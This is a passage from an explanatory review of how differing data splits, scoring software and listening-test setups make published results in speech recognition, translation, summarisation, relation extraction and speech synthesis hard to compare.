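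The four-class version also uses only about 55% of the roughly 10,000 recordings in IEMOCAP. Some of the rest have labels such as "frustrated", and some have no label because the annotators disagreed. Chou (2024), in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, calculates that 31% of the recordings are lost if one emotion must get more than half of the votes, and 25% if it only needs more votes than any other. In his example, a recording with two votes for frustration, two for anger and one for sadness is dropped under either rule. Recordings that divide human listeners are presumably hard for machines too, so a stricter rule should make the test easier.

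Papers from 2026 agree more on the labels than on the folds. *From Generative to Discriminative* (2026) and *SISER* (2026) both use the merged class and 5,531 recordings, counting 1,103 as angry and 1,084 as sad. (Antoniou and colleagues report 1,084 angry and 1,103 sad.) But *From Generative to Discriminative* uses five session folds instead of the recommended ten. *Causal Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2026) describes a different split as standard, with training on Sessions 2 to 4, validation on Session 1 and testing on Session 5 alone. *Beyond Text* (2026) keeps six emotions and 7,433 recordings.

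In *Emotion as a Distribution*, Lin, Yang and Chen (2026) include a table of recent IEMOCAP results that quotes each paper's own description of its folds. All five rival systems use the merged four-class labels, but only one uses ten speaker folds. Two papers mention only five-fold cross-validation, so readers can't tell whether the test speakers also appeared in the training data. One of those two also cuts the recordings into three-second clips. Lin and colleagues warn that the 78–80% scores from random splits are not comparable with the 70–75% scores from session folds.

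One paper compares its system's 73.0% with 71.79% for a rival, emotion2vec, but the first figure is unweighted accuracy and the second is weighted. The paper's system had a weighted accuracy of 71.4%, slightly below emotion2vec's.

Shared software can make many of these choices for its users. *EmoBox* (2024) supplies fixed splits for 32 emotion datasets in 14 languages, and Wu and colleagues supply theirs for six, but the two lead to different tests. *From Generative to Discriminative* uses four emotion classes, citing EmoBox, whereas Wu and colleagues keep all the original emotions because they consider excitement and happiness different feelings. They may well be right, but scores obtained under one standard cannot be compared with scores obtained under the other.

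### Relation extraction: three rules and a shrinking test set

Language researchers have had similar trouble with relation extraction, in which a program finds the entities in a text (people, places and organisations) and works out how they are related. In *Let's Stop Incorrect Comparisons in End-to-end Relation Extraction!*, Taillé, Guigue and colleagues (2020) reviewed papers on programs that do both steps and found several invalid comparisons.

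Take the invented sentence "Maria Silva works for Lisbon City Council". A program should find a person, an organisation and the relation "works for" between them. Researchers have used three rules to decide whether it succeeded. All of them require the right relation, but they differ on the entities:

- Under the Strict rule, the program must mark exactly the right words for each entity and give it the right type.
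- The Boundaries rule requires exactly the right words but ignores the type.
- The Relaxed rule requires the right type for at least one word of each entity, and the program may miss the other words.

| Program's answer | Strict | Boundaries | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maria Silva" (person) works for "Lisbon City Council" (organisation) | correct | correct | correct |
| "Maria Silva" (person) works for "Lisbon City Council" (place) | wrong | correct | wrong |
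| "Silva" (person) works for "Lisbon City Council" (organisation) | wrong | wrong | correct |

The most common mistake Taillé and colleagues found was comparing a new Boundaries score with older Strict scores. To measure the effect, they trained their own models and scored the same outputs under both rules. On ACE05, a dataset of news and conversations, the Boundaries rule added 2.5 to 3 points of F1, or roughly 5% of the score.

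A difference of 2.5 to 3 points is enough to reverse a ranking. In their table of published results on ACE05, the best Boundaries score is 63.4 and the best Strict score is 62.8. If the same difference applies to the system that scored 63.4, its Strict score would be between 60.4 and 60.9, about two points behind the other system instead of 0.6 ahead.

On CoNLL04, an older set of news articles, the choice between Strict and Boundaries scoring made almost no difference. CoNLL04 has only four entity types, and each relation always connects the same two, so a model that gets the relation right usually gets the types right as well. ACE05 has seven types, and its part-whole relation can connect nine pairs of them. A correction measured on one dataset may therefore be useless on another.

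One paper changed both the data and the scoring rule. It removed every sentence without a relation from ACE05's training and test data. It also ignored entity types and checked only the last word of each entity, although it described its rule in the terms normally used for Strict. Taillé and colleagues could find both changes only by reading the code.

Removing from a test set the sentences that contain no relation can raise a program's score, because anything the program marks in them is a false alarm. Suppose a test set contains 100 relations, and a program marks 100, of which 60 are right. Precision, recall and F1 are all 60%. If 15 of the 40 false alarms were in sentences without any relation, removing those sentences leaves 85 answers. Precision rises to 60 ÷ 85, or 71%, and F1 to 65%, although the program hasn't changed.

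After choosing their settings, some researchers train the final model on the training and validation data together, while others use only the training data. Combining the two is usual on CoNLL04, which has no agreed validation set, but practice varies on ACE05 and isn't always clear from the papers. When Taillé and colleagues added the validation data, the Strict scores of two of their models on ACE05 rose from 59.6 and 59.7 to 61.2. Scores varied by about a point between runs, so the exact gain is uncertain, but several published improvements on ACE05 are no bigger.

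Researchers using the ACE05 dataset also could not be sure that they all had the same text. A 2014 paper reported 10,573 sentences, but Taillé and colleagues counted 14,521 after running the preparation scripts that most researchers use. Yet the two counts were almost identical for entities (38,367 and 38,370) and relations (7,105 and 7,117). The scripts may have split the text into shorter sentences, or the earlier count may have left out sentences without entities. A third paper reported the same preparation but had only 6,642 relations, about 7% fewer. The licence does not let researchers share prepared versions of ACE05, so they can only check whether their versions match by comparing published counts of sentences, entities and relations.

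Two years later the descriptions were still unclear. Bassignana and Plank (2022), in *What Do You Mean by Relation Extraction?*, checked which parts of the task 27 conference papers from 2018 to 2021 had tackled. An important part is deciding whether two entities are related at all. They marked this step as unclear or simplified in more than a quarter of the papers, for example because the dataset had already left out most unrelated pairs. A test simplified in this way is easier for the same reason as the shortened ACE05.

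Bassignana and Plank also found that two datasets of scientific abstracts have 307 abstracts in common, but the abstracts are labelled differently in each. In one sentence, the annotators of one dataset marked two entities and a relation between them, while those of the other marked a single entity and therefore no relation. A program that found the relation would be scored as correct on the first dataset and wrong on the second.

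### Two test sets under one name

An official test set can exist in more than one version. Translation researchers have long used the English–German test from WMT 2014, an annual translation competition. The competition's set has 2,737 sentences, and the organisers later released a fuller one with just over 3,000. Two teams can therefore both report a BLEU score on "WMT'14 English–German" after translating different numbers of sentences. Post's scoring program lists the two sets under separate names, but this helps readers only if a team reports which one it used.

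Developers of language models sometimes leave out test items for technical reasons. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must repair a fault in real software. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it reported that the model solved 54.6% of 477 tasks, and explained that solutions to the other 23 could not run on its systems. It added that counting those 23 as failures would lower the score to 52.1%.

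The true score on all 500 tasks could also be higher. A score of 54.6% on 477 tasks means the model solved about 260. Its score on the full set would be 52.1% if it had solved none of the missing 23, and 56.7% if it had solved all of them, so another model with 55% on the full set could be ahead or behind. OpenAI published the figures needed for this calculation, but a table that copies only "54.6%" leaves them out.

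### Fixed splits or random ones

A fixed split would have prevented much of this trouble for emotion researchers, as section 23 of the Penn Treebank did for parsing researchers, but some researchers distrust fixed splits. In *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) retested nine part-of-speech taggers, programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, that had each set a record on the same standard split of the Wall Street Journal text. Some rankings did not reliably hold on new random splits. A system can lead on one fixed test partly by luck, and years of work on the same sentences can favour methods that happen to suit them. Gorman and Bedrick recommended comparing systems on randomly generated splits.

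Søgaard and colleagues (2021) replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random splits also give overly optimistic results. Random selection makes the test data resemble the training data, whereas new text usually differs from both. They prefer several independent test sets. Where that is impossible, they suggest splits that deliberately make the training and test data differ, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Bassignana and Plank draw on this paper and the one it answers to argue for more than one test set in relation extraction.

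*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026) supports the warning about random splits, using a public set of children's chest X-rays. Some researchers use the set's official split, while others pool all the images and divide them again. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple program to detect pneumonia from properties of the image files, such as dimensions, file size and compression settings, without using the pictures themselves. When they split the official training images at random, the program had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on healthy and on sick children) of 99.2%. On the official test images it had 49.6%, no better than guessing.

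The files of healthy and sick children evidently differed within the training images in some way that did not carry over to the test images. A network trained on randomly divided images could use this difference without learning anything about lungs. The official split exposed the problem, perhaps unintentionally.

The fixed split still has a large advantage for comparisons between papers, because every team tests on the same items. Gorman and Bedrick could run all nine taggers on every new split, but a reader with only two published scores can't. If each team draws its own random split, the test items differ, which adds another source of chance to the scores. Teams could avoid this by publishing the items in their random splits so that others can use the same ones. They could also report results on the fixed split for comparison with earlier work, and on several other splits to show how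 stable the result is.

### How often published scores disagree

IEMOCAP and ACE05 show how large the effect can be, but critics may have picked them because they were bad cases. In research on satellite imagery, *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* provides a broader measurement, covering 152 papers from 2019 to 2025. It used language models to extract 11,488 results and found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, with the same metric and the same general method of testing.

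| Gap between the highest and lowest reported score | Cases out of 252 |
|---|---|
| at least 5 points | 47 (19%) |
| at least 10 points | 18 (7%) |
| more than 20 points | 6 (2%) |

Most of the scores agreed closely, with a median gap of 0.1 points. Some of this agreement may mean little, though, because papers that copy a number from the same source will agree perfectly. The auditors note that a repeated score does not show that anyone reran the experiment. Leaving out copied scores would probably raise the median gap, but the auditors can't tell by how much, since papers often don't mark which scores they copied.

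The large gaps far exceed the point or so by which scores usually vary between runs. A model called CROMA scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another on a test of mapping cashew plantations. In a test of detecting changes in cities, one paper cut the images into tiles of 192 by 192 pixels, while another used overlapping crops of 128 by 128. The same model found 22.5% of the changed area in the first paper and 52.4% in the second. The auditors doubt that tiling alone explains so large a difference, but the causes are unknown because they did not rerun the experiments.

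The figure of 19% covers only results that at least two papers reported. The 152 papers used 401 different benchmarks, so most scores had no second result to compare them with. The figure also depends on sorting the results correctly by protocol. Five people checked a sample of results from 37 of the papers, and any two of them gave the same verdict only 68% of the time. They mostly disagreed about which protocol the paper had used or how much of the training data it had used, and rarely about the score itself.

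## One test set scored in different ways

Two teams that test on exactly the same items can still score their systems' outputs differently, because the usual metrics leave many details to whoever runs the scoring program. Researchers can isolate the effect of these details fairly easily by scoring one system's output several times with different settings. The system and test items stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the protocol. Researchers have done this for word error rate, BLEU and ROUGE. For synthetic speech, which people usually rate by ear, they have played the same recordings to different groups of listeners.

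### Word error rate

Suppose a speaker says "she paid twenty five dollars", and the reference transcript has those five words. A recogniser that prints "she paid $25" has made no real mistake, but the scoring program counts one substitution ("$25" for "twenty") and two deletions ("five" and "dollars"). That makes 3 errors in 5 words, an error rate of 60%. If the reference had "$25" and the recogniser printed the words, the program would count one substitution and two insertions against a reference of three words, an error rate of 100%.

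Text normalisation rewrites both transcripts in a standard form before scoring, here "she paid $25", which leaves no errors. It also shortens the reference from five words to three, so a real mistake, such as "he" for "she", now produces an error rate of 33% instead of 20%. This effect varies by language. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Digits* that the year 1984, spelled out, is one word in German, three in English and six in French.

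Kacprzak and Fraś measured how much the way numbers are written affects word error rate. VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, has two human transcripts of each recording, one mostly with digits and one with numbers in words. They treated one transcript as a recogniser's output and scored it against the other. They did the same for a small set of speeches from the Polish parliament, writing the version with digits themselves. The table shows the resulting word error rates.

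| Recordings | Neither normalised | Only one normalised (worst case) | Both normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxPopuli, English | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| VoxPopuli, Polish | 1.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Polish parliament | 2.2% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

A perfect recogniser could have an error rate of 2.2% on the Polish parliament speeches just because it wrote numbers differently from the reference. Normalising only the output or only the reference made the mismatch worse.

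Speech recognisers differ in how they write numbers. OpenAI's Whisper mostly uses digits, whereas NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 mostly uses words. On the Polish VoxPopuli recordings, Whisper led Canary by 0.1 points when numbers in the reference were written as words and by 1.0 when they were written as digits. When the reference and the models' output were both normalised, the lead was about 0.5.

Kacprzak and Fraś also prompted Whisper to write numbers as words. The prompt made it slightly less accurate on these recordings, with an error rate of 7.23% after normalisation, compared with 6.97% for ordinary Whisper. But when they scored both versions without normalising, against transcripts with numbers written as words, the prompted version seemed better, with an error rate of 7.52% compared with 7.85%. Normalising had the largest effect on the Polish parliament speeches, where applying it to both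 the transcripts and Whisper's output lowered ordinary Whisper's error rate from 15.34% to 13.32%.

Many researchers normalise transcripts with the code OpenAI published alongside Whisper, and the Open ASR Leaderboard's normaliser builds on it. In every language, this code converts text to lowercase and removes punctuation and anything in brackets. In English, it also expands contractions, changes British spellings to American ones and turns number words into digits. It skips these extra steps for other languages, so a recogniser that writes Polish or French numbers differently from the reference is marked down for differences that would not count as errors in English.

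Even the English rules sometimes fail. They split "a.m." into two words but leave "am" as one. They delete "mm" as a hesitation, even where it stands for millimetres. In one of Kacprzak and Fraś's examples, the reference is "One hundred, two, one, one" and the recogniser prints "100, 2, 1, 1". The normaliser removes the commas and joins the reference's numbers into 10211, but it leaves the recogniser's output as four words. The result is four errors against a one-word reference, an error rate of 400%. Such sequences are rare in speeches, but they could matter in recordings with many phone numbers.

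Kacprzak and Fraś wrote their own normaliser for Polish. It turns number words into digits, because the reverse would require choosing the right grammatical ending for every number. It made the two transcripts of the Polish parliament speeches match completely, though they had also used this set to check that the program worked. They say it still misses some ordinals and fractions.

The choice of scoring software affects error rates across many languages. In *OpenWER*, Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026) transcribed recordings in 52 languages with two recognisers and scored the same transcripts in three ways. The average error rate was 43.4% with the normaliser of JiWER, a popular scoring library, 39.6% with Whisper's normaliser and 35.7% with their own tool, OpenWER. In one language, the error rate was 24.8 percentage points lower with OpenWER than with Whisper's normaliser.

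Part of the reduction comes from compound words. OpenWER accepts "set up" where the reference has "setup", which lowered the error rate by 0.1 points in some languages and by up to 20 in others. The lower figure may not be more accurate, though, because any tool that ignores more differences will report fewer errors, even when some of those differences matter. OpenWER does not distinguish the noun "setup" from the verb "set up", for example. Its language-specific rules cover only English and German so far.

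Some researchers list the acceptable answers instead of rewriting the text. With *asr_eval*, a tool from Sedukhin and Kostin (2026), an annotator can write {10|ten} {mm|millimeters} in the reference, and the scoring program accepts any combination. The annotator can also put a wildcard where the speech is unclear, and the program accepts any words there, or none. This covers cases that normalisation rules usually can't, such as a word ending that the speaker swallowed. Sedukhin and Kostin cite McNamara and colleagues, who transcribed each recording twice, once with the hesitations and once in a tidier form. McNamara and colleagues got lower error rates by accepting both versions than with any normaliser they tried.

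Sedukhin and Kostin then tested whether a single reference transcript can mislead researchers about progress. They trained Whisper further on a Russian dataset of voice messages and tracked its error rate on 500 test recordings. The medium-sized model improved by about 3 points when scored against the original transcripts, with or without normalisation, but did not improve when scored against new transcripts that listed several correct answers. It had apparently learned the dataset's way of writing, including its spelling of a common swear word. A paper that used the original transcripts to compare this model with a rival not trained on the dataset would have reported a 3-point lead.

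However, the tool adds its own settings. The score depends on how often annotators use the wildcard, and *asr_eval* by default counts at most four extra words when a recogniser inserts a long run of them. An error rate from *asr_eval* therefore can't be compared directly with an ordinary one.

Researchers also use word error rate to evaluate other kinds of speech software, so the choice of recogniser becomes one of the settings. For example, speech enhancement programs remove noise from recordings, and researchers may judge them by how well a recogniser transcribes the results. In *Too Good to Be True*, De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) ran five enhancement systems on 30 noisy recordings and had recognisers and people transcribe the output. The table gives word accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate.

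| Who transcribed | Noisy original | Best of the five enhanced versions |
|---|---|---|
| QuartzNet, a small recogniser | 58.2% | 72.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 70.2% | 81.1% |
| Parakeet, a newer and larger recogniser | 95.0% | 89.8% |
| 20 human listeners | 85.6% | 81.2% |

A team using QuartzNet would conclude that enhancement makes speech easier to recognise, while a team using Parakeet would conclude the opposite. The human results agree with Parakeet's on this small sample. De Oliveira and colleagues note that papers often don't disclose the recogniser's setup or the normalisation. On a larger set of recordings, they found that leaving punctuation in the transcripts worsened the scores of QuartzNet and wav2vec 2.0 by about 10 points, because neither outputs punctuation. Leaving it in also changed the ranking of the enhancement systems in roughly one in six random resamples of the recordings.

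### BLEU

The word sequences that BLEU counts are one to four tokens long, and a token is a word or a punctuation mark. For each length, the scoring program calculates the machine translation's precision. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a penalty if the translation is shorter than the reference:

BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

A BLEU score depends on how the text is split into tokens. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues, 2020) studies programs that write comments for computer code, a task that researchers also score with BLEU. In one of its examples, the reference is "calls function foo()" and the program writes "uses function foo()". The score depends on whether the brackets count as separate tokens.

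| Matching sequences | Split only at spaces | Brackets split off as well |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Two tokens | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Three tokens | 0 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Four tokens | none to count | 1 of 2 |
| BLEU out of 100 | 0 | 67 |

The program's answer is the same in both columns. On a full test set the effect is much smaller, because the scoring program usually adds up the counts over thousands of sentences before calculating a score.

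Post measured how much the scoring method changes the result, using a translation system from the 2017 WMT competition. He took one set of the system's translations for each of twelve language directions and processed the translations and references in several common ways. For German to English, the system scored 31.2 with a popular tokeniser that researchers run themselves, 31.7 when he also split compounds such as "rich-text", and 33.0 with the competition's official script. The 1.8-point gap between the lowest and highest of these scores was the largest of the twelve directions, and the average gap was about 1.0. Ignoring capital letters added another 1.2 points to the official German–English score.

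BLEU scores on the same test set differ mainly because teams process the reference translation differently. BLEU is computed on tokens, so either the researcher or the scoring program has to split the system's output and the reference into tokens. When researchers split the reference themselves, each team in effect compares its system with a slightly different human translation.

This also makes serious mistakes easy. Older translation systems had a limited vocabulary, so their developers replaced rare words in the training data with a marker for unknown words. If a team accidentally did this to the reference translations as well, the system could match the marker without translating the word. Post tried it, and the English–Finnish score rose from 22.2 to 25.4. He also admits that an early version of his own workflow altered the references, which changed his scores by half a point.

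Settings other than tokenization also affect BLEU scores. A test set may have more than one human reference translation for each sentence, which gives the system more chances to match. The same English–Finnish system scored 22.04 with one reference translation and 25.25 with two. If no sequence of four tokens matches, the geometric mean is zero, so many programs smooth the counts by adding a small amount to them. Some programs calculate BLEU for each sentence and average the results instead of adding up the counts across the test set. Gros and colleagues found seven versions of BLEU in research on code comments and ran all seven on the same 5,000 pairs of comments. The scores ranged from 21.2 to 24.8, a wider spread than the gains that recent papers in that field had reported.

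Readers often can't find out which version a paper used. Post checked seven well-known translation papers and could not fully determine the settings of four, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also mentions another team that had split compound words but said so only on a website. A reader who had the outputs and knew the settings could convert between settings by rescoring the outputs.

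Post's remedy is SacreBLEU, a scoring program that many translation researchers have since adopted. It downloads the human translations of common test sets itself, so researchers never have to handle them. They download the source text, translate it, join the tokens of their output back into ordinary text and pass it to the program, which splits both sides in the same way. It then prints the score with a signature that records the settings. Post's example starts with the word "BLEU", followed by seven fields with a plus sign before each:

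| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c.mixed | capital letters count |
| l.en-de | English to German |
| #.1 | one human translation per sentence |
| s.exp | exponential smoothing |
| t.wmt14 | the official WMT 2014 test set (the fuller version would be wmt14/full) |
| tok.13a | the tokenisation of the official WMT script |
| v.1.2.10 | the version of SacreBLEU |

Newer versions write the fields differently but record much the same settings. Two papers with matching signatures used the same reference and the same arithmetic, and if the signatures differ, a reader can see which settings differ. The signature doesn't cover what happened before scoring, so a team that forgets to join its tokens back into ordinary text will get a distorted score with a normal signature.

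The default settings can also be wrong for unusual kinds of text. Some researchers translate sign language using glosses, which are written labels for signs, such as "HAMBURG1*" or "$INDEX1". In *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses*, Müller, Jiang and colleagues (2022) scored a single gloss sentence with SacreBLEU and got 25.61 with the default tokenisation and 10.18 with tokenisation switched off. The default splits symbols such as "*" and "$" from the labels, and the symbols then match even when the signs are wrong. Müller and colleagues recommend switching tokenisation off for glosses and publishing the signature. Ten of the 14 gloss translation papers they reviewed did not give enough information to tell exactly how BLEU had been calculated.

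### ROUGE

ROUGE has had a standard program almost from the start, a script called ROUGE-1.5.5 by the metric's inventor, Chin-Yew Lin. Its ROUGE-1 score counts the single words two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of words. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each can be reported as precision, recall or F1. Many researchers found it more convenient to use other people's packages, which were supposed to give the same results.

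*Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) investigated how well this had worked. Grusky collected about 100,000 papers from the main machine learning and language processing venues up to the end of 2022 and found 2,834 that calculated ROUGE scores. He inspected the published code of 831 of them and recorded what each paper disclosed, using automatic search rules and manual checks. Only 35% of the 2,834 papers named the software they had used, and 5% listed its settings.

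To see how much the settings matter, Grusky scored one simple system, Lead-3, in ten ways. Lead-3 summarises a news article by copying its first three sentences. He used articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, a standard test set for summarisation, and compared each result with the F1 score from the original script's default settings.

| Change | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply stemming | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
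| Ignore very common words | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| Don't split the text into sentences | no effect | no effect | −11.17 |
| Report recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| *Average difference among the top five systems* | *0.50* | *0.18* | *0.53* |

Stemming removes word endings, so that "walked" in one summary matches "walking" in the other. Grusky suspects that about half of published scores use it and half don't. In his test of one system on one dataset, stemming added 1.68 points to ROUGE-1, more than three times the average difference among the top five systems. The exact gain will differ elsewhere, but stemming can only create matches, so it should raise most scores.

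A difference in stemming may have affected a well-known comparison between the language models BART and PEGASUS. Their published ROUGE-1 scores on the CNN and Daily Mail articles are 44.16 for BART and 44.17 for PEGASUS. According to Grusky, BART's developers apparently scored it without stemming, while PEGASUS's developers used stemming. If BART gained as much from stemming as Lead-3 did, it would score about 45.8 and lead by more than 1.5 points.

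The package that BART's developers seem to have used to score it no longer gives the original score under its default settings. The package had no stemming until October 2019, when its maintainers added it as an option. They turned it on by default in 2020. If a paper names the package but not the version, readers can't tell whether its scores were computed with stemming.

Grusky also tested the 17 unofficial packages that at least two papers had cited. He ran each on about 13,000 of Lead-3's summaries and compared every score with the original script's. All but one package gave at least some different scores. Some applied stemming incorrectly or not at all, some removed common words by default, and many calculated ROUGE-L incorrectly. The one correct package comes bundled with an incorrect one of the same name. Of the papers that named their software, 76% had used a package with errors.

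The share of scores that are wrong by an amount that matters may be lower than 76%, because Grusky counted any departure from the original script as an error. The packages also differ greatly in accuracy. Google's package matched the script on every ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 score without stemming, but its default version of ROUGE-L was wrong for 97% of the summaries. Another package's ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores were wrong for every summary. Grusky's estimate that more than 2,000 papers used faulty software assumes that faulty packages are about as common in papers that don't name their package as in those that do.

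Grusky also calls only 20% of the papers reproducible and compares this with psychology, where a large project reproduced 39% of studies. The two percentages measure different things, because Grusky checked whether a paper or its code gave enough detail to repeat the scoring, while the psychologists repeated experiments to see whether the effects appeared again.

A Microsoft package for scoring image captions gives recall extra weight in its F-score, using a factor of 1.2 instead of 1. The package's history suggests that its developers confused two options of the original script. On Lead-3, this weighting adds 1.33 points to ROUGE-1. According to Grusky, nearly every paper on image captions has used this package, so their scores are too high. Like parsing scores from evalb, they may still be comparable with one another, and would mislead mainly when compared with scores from another program.

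To show how much ROUGE scores can be inflated, Grusky rescored Lead-3 with a popular but faulty package and carefully chosen settings. The result, which he called "Rogue-3", had a ROUGE-1 score of 73.89, compared with 40.34 for Lead-3 with the original script and 47.78 for the best real system in his comparison. He refuses to explain his method in the main text, in imitation of the papers he criticises, and gives the settings only in an appendix.

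ROUGE shows that a standard program isn't enough if people find it inconvenient and replace it without checking the results. Grusky's test, which needs only a set of summaries and the original script, would have caught most of the errors before anyone published scores from these packages. He asks for stricter reporting rules and a proper way to correct published papers. At the time, none of the five big conferences that he surveyed outside language processing had a formal policy on corrections.

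### Listening tests for synthetic speech

Researchers test software that reads text aloud by asking people how natural it sounds, because there is no single right answer. In the most common test, listeners hear one recording at a time and rate it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average is the system's mean opinion score, or MOS. In a variant described in *TTSDS2* (2025), listeners hear two recordings together and rate which is better on a scale from −3 to +3.

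A MOS depends on what else the listeners hear, even though it looks like an absolute grade. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started from a large earlier test in which listeners had rated recordings from 187 sources. These were mostly speech synthesis and voice conversion systems from more than a decade of research, with some natural speech. Cooper and Yamagishi then ran four new tests with recordings from the same collection, using only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 sources respectively.

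Some sources lost about a point in every new test, though scores should have stayed about the same if listeners had a fixed standard. The largest drop was 1.28 points, for a 2011 system that came last among the final 11 sources. In the original test, no recording from these 11 sources had received a rating of 1, but many did when listeners heard nothing worse. People tend to use the whole scale, whatever the quality of the recordings they hear.

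The new tests also had new listeners, who may have been stricter. This could explain some of the fall, particularly as the largest drops were already about a point when half of the sources remained. But stricter listeners should have lowered every source's score, and the drops were concentrated among the lowest-ranked sources in each test, while a few of the best gained slightly. Listeners kept some sense of absolute quality, since they still gave high ratings more often than low ones.

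A narrower test can also distinguish good systems better. Among the top 11 sources, only two pairs had a statistically significant difference in the original test, compared with 25 in the smallest new test. Researchers who want to separate good systems should therefore test them without much weaker ones, but the scores will then look worse than those in papers that included weak systems.

The same thing probably happens across the literature as the technology improves. Cooper and Yamagishi trace the scores of Google's Tacotron 2, which its developers described as close to human speech when they reported a score of 4.53 in 2018. It scored 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. These tests used different listeners, sentences and training data, so the systems it was compared with can't fully explain the decline. Cooper and Yamagishi also cite a more controlled retest of three systems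 from a 2013 competition. When listeners heard these alongside four modern systems, the older ones scored a full point lower than before but stayed in the same order.

The choice of listeners can matter as much. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023), in *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, had three well-known text-to-speech systems read the same 50 English sentences and added a human recording of each. They ran more than ten tests with these 200 recordings, changing only details that papers often leave out. For three of the tests, they recruited workers from different countries through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

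| Speaker | United States | United Kingdom | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSpeech 2 | 3.73 | 2.64 | 3.58 |
| Tacotron 2 | 3.73 | 2.87 | 3.62 |
| VITS | 3.79 | 3.17 | 4.10 |
| Human recording | 3.87 | 3.71 | 4.15 |

A paper that used British listeners would report that VITS sounds clearly less natural than a person, by 0.54 points. With American or Indian listeners, the gap is less than 0.1 points, and the paper might claim human-quality speech. Chiang and colleagues offer several possible reasons, such as different accents, different headphones and more tolerance among American listeners, but their test can't separate the effects of these.

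Some of the listeners may have paid little attention. Chiang and colleagues gave 90 workers ten pairs of recordings, each with one human and one synthetic voice, and asked which sounded more natural. More than half showed no consistent preference for the human, though all 90 had good records on the website, the usual criterion for selecting workers. Unscreened workers had rated FastSpeech 2 slightly higher than Tacotron 2, but the 29 workers who did well on this test rated Tacotron 2 higher by 0.34 points.

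The wording of the question also changed the ranking. VITS scored 3.98 and came first by a wide margin when listeners were asked about distortion, but scored 2.95 and came last by a narrow one when they were also told to consider fluency, intonation, noise and other qualities. A different group of nine people answered each version, so individual taste may explain part of the change. The drop of about a point is still large, and asking only about distortion seems likely to favour a system with clean sound but odd intonation.

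Papers seldom give enough detail for readers to adjust for these differences. Chiang and colleagues checked 80 papers from Interspeech 2022, a large speech conference, and found that none gave enough information to repeat the listening test exactly. Sixty-two didn't say where the listeners were recruited, 68 didn't say how they were screened, and 51 left out the instructions. Nine used half-point steps on the rating scale, although the recommended scale has whole points.

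Current advice is not to compare a MOS with one from another paper. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) included this in a checklist for reviewers in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*. Researchers who want to compare their system with a rival should include the rival in their own listening test. They should also report the number of listeners, recordings per system and ratings per recording, as well as the question listeners were asked, the rating scale and the statistical test. Cooper and colleagues add that direct comparisons of two recordings can reveal finer differences than a MOS. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise call for listeners to rate old and new speech together in one test, and for researchers to follow ITU-T P.808, an existing standard for online listening tests.

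Better reporting largely makes BLEU scores comparable, but it would not be enough for scores from listening tests. Anyone can run the same version of SacreBLEU on another translation, whereas researchers cannot repeat a listening test with the same listeners in the same frame of mind. Better reporting still helps readers judge a single test and see whether its listeners resemble the people who will use the product.

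Software that predicts a MOS gives a recording the same score every time, but that score depends on the ratings used to train the software. Yang and colleagues mention DNSMOS, which was trained on recordings that software had cleaned of noise. Many researchers use it for synthetic voices, which have different faults. Cooper and colleagues ask authors to call such figures "predicted MOS", because some papers have presented them as human ratings.

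Other automatic measures of synthetic speech also have settings. Developers often run a recogniser on synthetic speech, usually of sentences from LibriSpeech, and report the word error rate. Yang and colleagues found that the developers of VALL-E, an early voice-cloning system, used 1,234 recordings, while those of two later systems used only 40. Developers also measure how closely a cloned voice resembles the short sample that the system imitates. VALL-E's developers left this sample out of the recording they scored, but the developers of its successor, VALL-E 2, included it, so part of their recording was a copy of the voice it was supposed to match.

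To include a rival system in a new listening test, a team needs recordings of that system's output. If the system's developers have released the model, the team can make new recordings, though perhaps not with the best settings. If they have published only a few samples on a web page, the team has to use those, which the developers may have picked because they sounded good. If developers published the audio for every test sentence, later teams could play the same recordings to their own listeners.

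## Language models and agents run under different conditions

The settings behind a word error rate or a BLEU score apply only after a system has produced its output. With a language model, testers must also choose how to phrase each question and how to find the answer in the model's response. They build these choices into an evaluation harness, software that presents the test items, collects the model's answers and scores them. For agents, testers must also decide such things as which tools the agents can use and how long they may work.

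### One question, six readings

Prompts for a multiple-choice test differ in whether they name the subject, list the options or begin with "Question:". They often include worked examples, usually five solved questions of the same kind, to show the model what form an answer should take. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so the harness can get an answer by comparing the probabilities of the options, without the model writing anything. Alternatively, the model writes a reply and the harness searches it for an answer.

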